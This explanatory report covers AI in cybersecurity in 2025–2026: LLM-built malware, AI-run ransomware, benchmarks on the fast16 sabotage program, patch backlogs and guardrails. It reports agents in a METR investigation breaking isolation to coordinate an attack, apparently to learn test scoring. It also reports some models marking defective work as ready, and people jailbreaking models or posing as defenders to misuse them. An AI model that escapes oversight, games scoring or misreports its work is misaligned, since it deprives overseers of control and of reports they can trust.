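Guerrero-Saade's colleagues at SentinelLabs have studied criminal use most closely, and their early findings were undramatic. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), by Alex Delamotte, Vitaly Kamluk and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a search for malware that has a language model write its harmful code while it runs. The code is different each time, which defeats detection tools that search for known code. But the malware has to contain its instructions for the model and usually a key to somebody's account, and the researchers found samples by searching for those. One sample, MalTerminal, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program that gives the attacker remote control. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used MalTerminal on a victim, and an AI company can disable this kind of malware by cancelling the key.

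In *LLMs & Ransomware* (2025), Bernadett-Shapiro, Delamotte and their colleague Jim Walter found that language models were increasing the speed and volume of ransomware crews' work, but they saw no new methods. Crews were using the models for routine tasks such as writing convincing emails in languages that none of their members speak, or picking out the valuable files among thousands of stolen ones. A Russian-speaking crew, for example, could use a model to identify a folder of Turkish invoices that it might once have overlooked. Guerrero-Saade was not an author of either study.

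Both studies predate Mythos Preview, and 2026 brought stronger cases. In May, Google reported a zero-day that criminals had built with AI. Bronwen Aker of the podcast AI Security Ops described it as the first of its kind used in "a real mass exploitation campaign". The hosts discussed it in *The AI powered 10x patch tsunami has arrived*, whose notes put "AI-written" in quotation marks. Some caution about the label makes sense, because it is hard to prove who or what wrote a piece of code. The use of the zero-day in a mass campaign is more informative. A spy service would normally save a zero-day for a few important targets, since wide use gets it noticed and fixed. Criminals who use one on everybody at once must expect to make their money before the fix arrives, or to get another one cheaply.

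That summer the security company Sysdig published its findings on JADEPUFFER, which it called the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) more cautiously calls it "the, or maybe a, first documented case" of a language model carrying out such an attack from end to end for a criminal. IBM's *Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the high stakes of AI safeguards* notes that not every expert accepts the claim. Investigators have to infer whether an agent chose each step or a person ran scripts, and the two can leave similar traces. Even if the sceptics are right, somebody automated a whole extortion attack.

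The year's largest theft, $6.34 billion taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, doesn't fit the pattern. The hosts traced it to one compromised laptop belonging to the staff who run Binance's systems. They asked whether AI had helped, but could only speculate. The FBI has since blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group of state employees who steal for money. In April the panel had covered a six-month confidence trick against the crypto platform Drift Protocol, which showed what North Korea can do through patience alone.

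Lower costs from AI would also have made almost no difference at Binance. Cutting the cost of the operation from $5 million to $500,000 would have saved the attackers less than a tenth of one percent of what they stole. Cheap labour matters far more to a gang whose typical victim pays $20,000.

### Unskilled attackers

Kirschbaum's interview had a segment on how "script kiddies", beginners who run other people's hacking tools, now "get the full gamut". Researchers at Cisco's Talos group have seen a more modest effect. According to their podcast, Beers with Talos, AI helps inexperienced attackers break in "only to leave them wondering what to do next". Someone who doesn't know what a company's account server is won't think to look for it.

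That gap protects victims only while the model just gives advice. If an agent can run the rest of the intrusion, its owner doesn't need to know the next step. But AI won't necessarily keep the intruder from being caught afterwards. Episode 104 also covered the arrest of a teenager linked to the gang Scattered Spider. Investigators tracked him with the help of an identifier that Windows assigns to each device. Few people outside Microsoft knew that the identifier could be used this way, and a beginner's AI might not have warned him about it.

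Beginners depend on whatever models they can get, so access to open-source models matters to them. In a discussion of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, Guerrero-Saade said that a frontier lab opposing open source looks weak, according to Three Buddy Problem. His position has a drawback, because open-weight models are also the natural choice for a criminal who wants no company watching. But a gang needs only one copy, and no law can recall models that people have already downloaded, so restrictions would mostly bind people who obey them.

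### The argument over agent swarms

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became front-page news in early September 2026, with talk of secret "AI civilizations" and politicians calling for a ban on superintelligence. In episode 112, the hosts said the panic goes away if you replace "agents" with "Python", a common programming language. "Hundreds of Python scripts attacked a company" sounds like a badly supervised test, and people would naturally ask who ran the scripts and why nobody checked the logs. The hosts also asked whether anyone knew what had happened, and what security expertise the well-funded AI safety groups had. A week later, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, they discussed how "the doomer argument falls apart". The notes do not attribute the Python comparison or the "doomer" remark to Guerrero-Saade.

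The substitution is useful for assigning blame but describes the agents' actions poorly, because a script follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, and nobody had written these. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. That is far from a wish to kill anyone, so METR's findings count against both the wilder headlines and the hosts' joke.

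The panel treated swarms as a practical problem. Episode 112 had a segment on how a company's security team could defend against them, and Raiu later complained about a document that he thought served policymakers better than the defenders who would have to survive "a thousand-agent swarm". The hosts mainly disagree with people who treat the breach as a step towards extinction, and that disagreement doesn't settle how much damage a hacker can do with agents.

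The UK AI Security Institute has since published better evidence on that. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

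Some of the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. The tests show that an AI can run a whole attack, which settles the first half of the question from episode 104, but they don't resolve the question of the 14 detections. A government agency with analysts on duty all night might have stopped the same models early.

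The garden furniture maker has no analysts on duty, so its network is effectively undefended on an ordinary weekend. Suppose a gang expects one such firm in fifty to pay a $20,000 ransom. That averages $400 per victim, which is too little to pay a skilled intruder for a day's work but enough to cover $168 of computing and leave a profit. The gang would still need a model of that strength without its safeguards, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Once it has one, it can afford to attack thousands of firms that were previously too small to be worth attacking.

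## Does he expect attackers or defenders to come out ahead?

Guerrero-Saade thinks defenders can come out ahead, but in his recorded remarks he doesn't predict that they will. He was optimistic in London in June 2026, but warned that unless security people spelled out what they needed from AI, the industry would "repeat the same failure pattern, just at a faster pace", as Witts reports. His best evidence that defenders can come out ahead is from malware analysis, where his team has measured what the models can do, while the evidence on fixing flaws is much less encouraging.

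### What AI did for the fast16 investigation

The sabotage program fast16 is a good test because people misread what it does. It looks like an ordinary Windows service with two components hidden inside. One of them, a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, contains 101 rules for finding and replacing pieces of other programs' code. Its target was LS-DYNA, an engineering package that can model the behaviour of nuclear weapons. The driver is easy to mistake for a rootkit, a tool that conceals an intruder's files.

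Vitaly Kamluk of SentinelLabs asked five models to analyse fast16 on their own, and all failed. According to the SentinelLabs article that Red Sky Alliance reposted, the best one concluded that it was a rootkit and got no further. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were far more useful as assistants. They cut a job that had taken Kamluk three weeks to between eight and ten hours, and SentinelLabs thought a less experienced reverse engineer could do the job with AI assistance. Guerrero-Saade probably meant this job when he talked in London about weeks turning into hours. The comparison may overstate AI's benefit a little, because it is easier to steer a model through a problem that a colleague has already solved.

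Expertise also helps people know when to stop, because a model can produce support for a wrong theory for as long as somebody keeps asking. *Find 50,000 Bugs, Fix Zero* (2026), a Security Conversations interview with Bernadett-Shapiro that Guerrero-Saade co-hosted, covered how AI "broke the case open" and why only an analyst's own knowledge prevents "rabbit-hole psychosis".

In July 2026 the team turned the investigation into a benchmark with eight stages. The model gets the malware, IDA Pro (a standard tool for reading compiled programs), and a sealed workspace without internet access. In the first stage it must label the program's functions and data, extract the hidden components, and tie every finding to a specific place in the code. Later stages introduce copies of LS-DYNA and two other engineering packages that turn out to be unsuitable targets, along with other researchers' published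 claims. The last stage adds new files to test whether the model can revise a conclusion without overreacting. The team judged the labelled code as well as the written report, which makes it harder for a convincing report to hide weak analysis.

GPT-5.5 sometimes worked nonstop for a day or two but never got past the first stage. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 ran once on a $100 budget, lost 113 functions and had to restore them from a backup. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but kept marking work as ready that still had visible defects. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all eight stages in each of its three runs. It was the only public model to finish, according to Three Buddy Problem's *OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, reward hacking ethics, benchmarking fast16* (2026). SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September webinar, reports that two of six model families finished,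 so the other was presumably a restricted model or a later addition.

Sol also made serious mistakes. It found that some of the 101 rules also matched code in the two unsuitable packages, and suggested that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. Then it checked whether the matches formed a meaningful series of changes. They did in LS-DYNA, but in the other packages they were scattered fragments, often triggered by generic code. Sol withdrew its theory and corrected the work that depended on it. SentinelLabs had made similar observations early in its own investigation and thought Sol's reasons for rejecting the theory were better than its own.

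There are reasons to be careful with this result. The team did few runs per model, and people stepped in at important moments. SentinelLabs had also published its findings on fast16 before the test, so a newer model could have learned some of the answers in training. Guerrero-Saade sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, according to the biography accompanying *Steps to an Ecology of Cyber*, his 2025 LABScon keynote on how AI may change the cost and structure of security. That role is a good reason to want a second opinion when his team ranks an OpenAI model first.

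*SRE-Bench*, a test from Columbia University's DAPLab, avoids the training problem by using private programs. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the 19 programs and protecting them with 44 techniques that make analysis harder. The best of five frontier models fully solved 31.5 percent of the programs. Models are therefore still some way from doing reverse engineering unsupervised.

Guerrero-Saade's own test of Claude Opus 5, which stalled at 25 percent, similarly suggests that someone on a security team has to check which model can do the work. He made much the same argument in 2025 for paying to test models. Three Buddy Problem's *Inside OpenAI's Black Hat Confession* (2026) lists the Opus 5 test without identifying the task. If it was the fast16 benchmark, 25 percent would be two of the eight stages. Opus 5 was about two weeks old at the time, and SentinelLabs was not sure that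 Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were better than 4.6 for its purposes.

### Flaws pile up faster than fixes

An analyst who understands a piece of malware sooner can use that knowledge the same day, but finding a flaw protects people only after someone writes a fix and they install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than writing or installing fixes. Suppose the volunteers behind a small software library can fix five flaws a week and used to get four reports. If AI raises that to 40, their backlog grows by 35 a week, and an attacker using AI may find any of the same flaws. Even prominent flaws can stay unpatched for a long time. Palmiotti's October interview with Three Buddy Problem covered why the flaws she had used at Pwn2Own were still unpatched.

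That month the hosts also asked why models that find flaws can't fix them. Perri Adams's argument about verifiers explains part of the difficulty, because a fix is harder to check than an exploit. It must not break the software for users, including those who rely on undocumented quirks, and it must close the hole completely. Grattafiori's company uses models to search for incomplete fixes, and attackers can do the same, so a hurried patch may lead them to the next flaw.

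Releasing a good fix creates another problem, because attackers can learn from it. Three Buddy Problem's *Mythos, Fable, and Anthropic's Big Trust Problem* (2026) discussed AI-written n-day exploits and the "death of the patch window". Suppose the garden furniture maker tests each update for two weeks before installing it on its file-transfer server. That was sensible when an attacker needed a month to write an exploit. If a model can write one in an afternoon, the company is exposed for almost the whole two weeks, but installing the update immediately might stop its suppliers from sending drawings.

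The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the mean time to exploit has become negative, meaning that attacks begin, on average, before the patch is out. If attackers exploit one flaw ten days after its patch and another 30 days before, the mean is minus ten days. Patching is still worthwhile, because the first attackers may reach only a few victims before everyone else learns of the flaw.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, announced a 30-day disclosure deadline in November while the hosts were recording. For years it had generally given makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. A shorter deadline makes sense if someone else's model will soon find the same flaw, but it is hard on makers that already have more reports than they can handle.

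PHP2Shell, the flaw that led governments to take websites offline in October 2026, combined most of these problems. Guerrero-Saade and Naraine discussed the dispute over credit, which involved the security company Wiz and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and how the software company Chainguard broke the embargo. An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Embargoes used to give defenders time, but according to tl;dr sec, a rumour is now enough for an AI agent to find the exploit itself.

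The newsletter describes three ways around this, none of which works well for a small open-source project. Developers can prepare the fix in a private copy of their code on GitHub, but they can't run their automatic tests there. They can release fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome, but Chrome is one program that updates itself, while a library may be included in a hundred products that its developers don't control. Large cloud companies can block malicious traffic before it reaches their customers, but a volunteer project has no network in which to do that.

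The two hosts also asked whether PHP2Shell was a failure of SBOMs (software bills of materials), which list the components in a product. A ministry can learn from such a list that it uses PHP, but it still needs a tested fix and someone to install it on a Saturday. They discussed twenty years of "technical debt" in PHP, meaning old shortcuts that nobody has fixed, and who should pay to maintain open-source software. Money for maintainers would probably help more than another bug-finding model.

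So far there have been fewer victims than the attackers' theoretical advantage would suggest. Palmiotti's interview had a segment called "Where's the exploitpocalypse?" Many criminals already have more ways in than they have time to use, so finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more victims. That could change if AI agents take over the rest of the work of an attack.

### Guardrails and rationed access

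Frontier models are some of the best tools for defenders, but their guardrails can block defensive work. When Hugging Face investigated its breach in July, the guardrails hindered the investigation, according to Three Buddy Problem's *Episode Archive*. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and malicious code, and a filter may treat them as if an attacker had typed them. A later episode covered Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

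The hosts had been complaining about the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 for weeks. When the model returned from its suspension in July, they said the filters were so aggressive that the word "exploit" could get a user moved to a weaker model. *The Claude Fable Saga*, a podcast from the security company WatchGuard, relayed Anthropic's estimate that about 5 percent of all requests would trigger such a switch. Security staff probably hit the filters far more often, since their work is full of words like "exploit".

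In June the panel had been angrier about downgrades that Anthropic didn't tell paying users about. An analyst who knows that a weaker model has answered can double-check the answer, but one who doesn't know may trust a bad one. Guerrero-Saade had complained a year earlier that Anthropic changed a model without telling him, so this is one of his more consistent criticisms.

Access to the strongest models also depends on who the customer is. For a short time in mid-June, the best models from both Anthropic and OpenAI required some form of clearance from the American government. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI on his blog as saying that it limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI opened Sol to everyone in July, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for cleared partners in its Glasswing programme. A large security company can hope to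 become a cleared partner, but a hospital with two security staff probably can't.

The companies have good reasons for restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three models in the series as "High capability" in cybersecurity under the company's own risk framework, and describes corresponding safeguards. It is also hard to tell from a request who is making it. The Chinese operators who misused Claude Code in 2025 got it to help them by posing as defensive testers, so relaxing the rules for anyone who claims to be a defender would also give spies more access. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore set up programmes that loosen the limits for customers they have vetted.

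The June suspension shows how hard it is to separate defensive use from offensive use. Officials acted over what they called a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its limits. Katie Moussouris and the hosts read the Amazon paper behind the decision and found a model responding to requests such as "fix this code", which is routine work for defenders. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and its answer can be useful to an attacker who has the same code.

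The hosts of Three Buddy Problem wondered in *The AI-powered 10x patch tsunami has arrived. Now what?* whether guardrails were just "elaborate security theater". Their best argument is that open-weight models do the work anyway. A benchmark by Guerrero-Saade's own team weakens that argument a little, because GLM-5.2 performed far worse than Sol, though one cheap run is weak evidence and GLM-5.3 has since replaced GLM-5.2. Restrictions probably delay attackers by some months on the hardest jobs, but mostly inconvenience defenders on easier ones.

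Guerrero-Saade's complaint about products that are "convenient" to sell is partly about what the labs chose to build. SentinelLabs offers a fairly generous explanation for the labs' focus on finding flaws, which is that coding agents would otherwise produce insecure software on a huge scale. That is a good reason, but it comes from the needs of the labs' own products. People who investigate attacks need a model that can keep track of a long case as the evidence changes, and until Sol they had little sign that anyone was building one.

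### His remedies

His most practical proposal is to give skilled staff their own AI budgets, and the fast16 tests give a rough idea of the cost. They used more than 23 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. At Sol's list price of $5 per million input tokens, that would cost about $115,000. But almost 94 percent of it was repeated text, which providers charge for at a discount. At a 90 percent discount, the bill would be about $18,000, plus the extra price of the text the models wrote. The tests used several models at different prices, so these figures only indicate the scale. A security company can easily afford that, but the furniture maker has no reverse engineer who could use the budget.

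The AI-written operating system he argued for in April is much more ambitious. The week before, Three Buddy Problem had covered an attack that spread through LiteLLM, Trivy and Checkmarx, tools that many developers use, into thousands of software pipelines. A system that runs no outside code would block that kind of attack, but it also couldn't run the furniture maker's accounting package unless an AI rewrote it. The idea seems better suited to machines with one job, such as a firewall or a file-transfer server. If every organisation had its own version, attackers couldn't reuse an exploit, but at around $1,300 each, they could afford to write a new one for a valuable target.

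In July 2026 he wanted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, "burned down" and vulnerable devices "bricked", or made permanently unusable. The demands are probably connected, because the CFAA makes it a crime to damage somebody else's computer without permission. They respond to a real problem, since the owner of an old router may never notice that Volt Typhoon is using it to hide an attack on somebody else, and so has little reason to replace it.

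But a stranger who disables a router can't know what depends on it, which might be a shop's card reader or an elderly person's alarm. Guerrero-Saade has studied the effects of disabling devices in bulk, which the AcidRain malware did to modems in 2022. A safer version would make manufacturers responsible for switching off devices they no longer update, after warning the owners. That would give people less protection from devices whose makers have gone out of business, but it wouldn't require letting outsiders destroy equipment.

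### The short run and the long run

During the PHP2Shell episode, Guerrero-Saade and Naraine discussed the old security question of whether flaws are "sparse or dense". If a program has 100 flaws and defenders fix 90, an attacker who finds one of the original flaws at random has a 10 percent chance that it is still open. If the program has 10,000 flaws, that chance is 99.1 percent after the same 90 fixes. Better bug finding therefore eventually favours defenders if flaws are sparse, because the flaws run out, but if flaws are dense, defenders could patch for years with little effect.

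Attackers don't search at random, however. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so fixing those helps even in a program with thousands of others. The benefit lasts until a stronger model finds flaws that the earlier ones missed. Defenders can also run a new model on software before releasing it, when fixes take little work and nobody has to install a patch. New software should therefore benefit sooner than the old systems that most organisations run.

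Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told the show in October that the industry faced its biggest ever forced correction of technical debt, which implies a painful period followed by something better. The NCSC is preparing for a wave of patches and wants makers of edge devices to record enough data for investigators to see what happened. This is less drastic than bricking devices, but it deals with some of the same neglected equipment.

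Whitehouse's long-term view is only partly hopeful. He expects small, capable models could bring back self-spreading worms around 2030. A worm that carried its own model would not depend on a key that an AI company could cancel, unlike the malware SentinelLabs studied in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026) reports that his colleague Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, had become less sceptical about AI's importance over the previous year and spoke in London of "maximum uncertainty".

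Two of the show's other October guests seem to disagree about costs. Grattafiori thinks offence is cheap and defence almost unaffordable, while Todoroff expects attackers' costs to keep rising. They may have different targets in mind. Todoroff's company works for governments, whose targets often have good defences and improve them each year, while an ordinary company has to protect old software with a small staff. Adams's work on verifiers suggests that the gap between offence and defence could narrow if a program could check a fix as reliably as it checks an exploit, because models could then repair software at closer to the speed at which they find flaws.

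Palmiotti advised defenders to "design for containment", which means building a network so that a break-in at one point doesn't give access to the rest. The furniture maker could keep its customer records where neither the file-transfer server nor an ordinary office account can reach them. It could do that this month, without knowing how many flaws the server has or who will find the next one.
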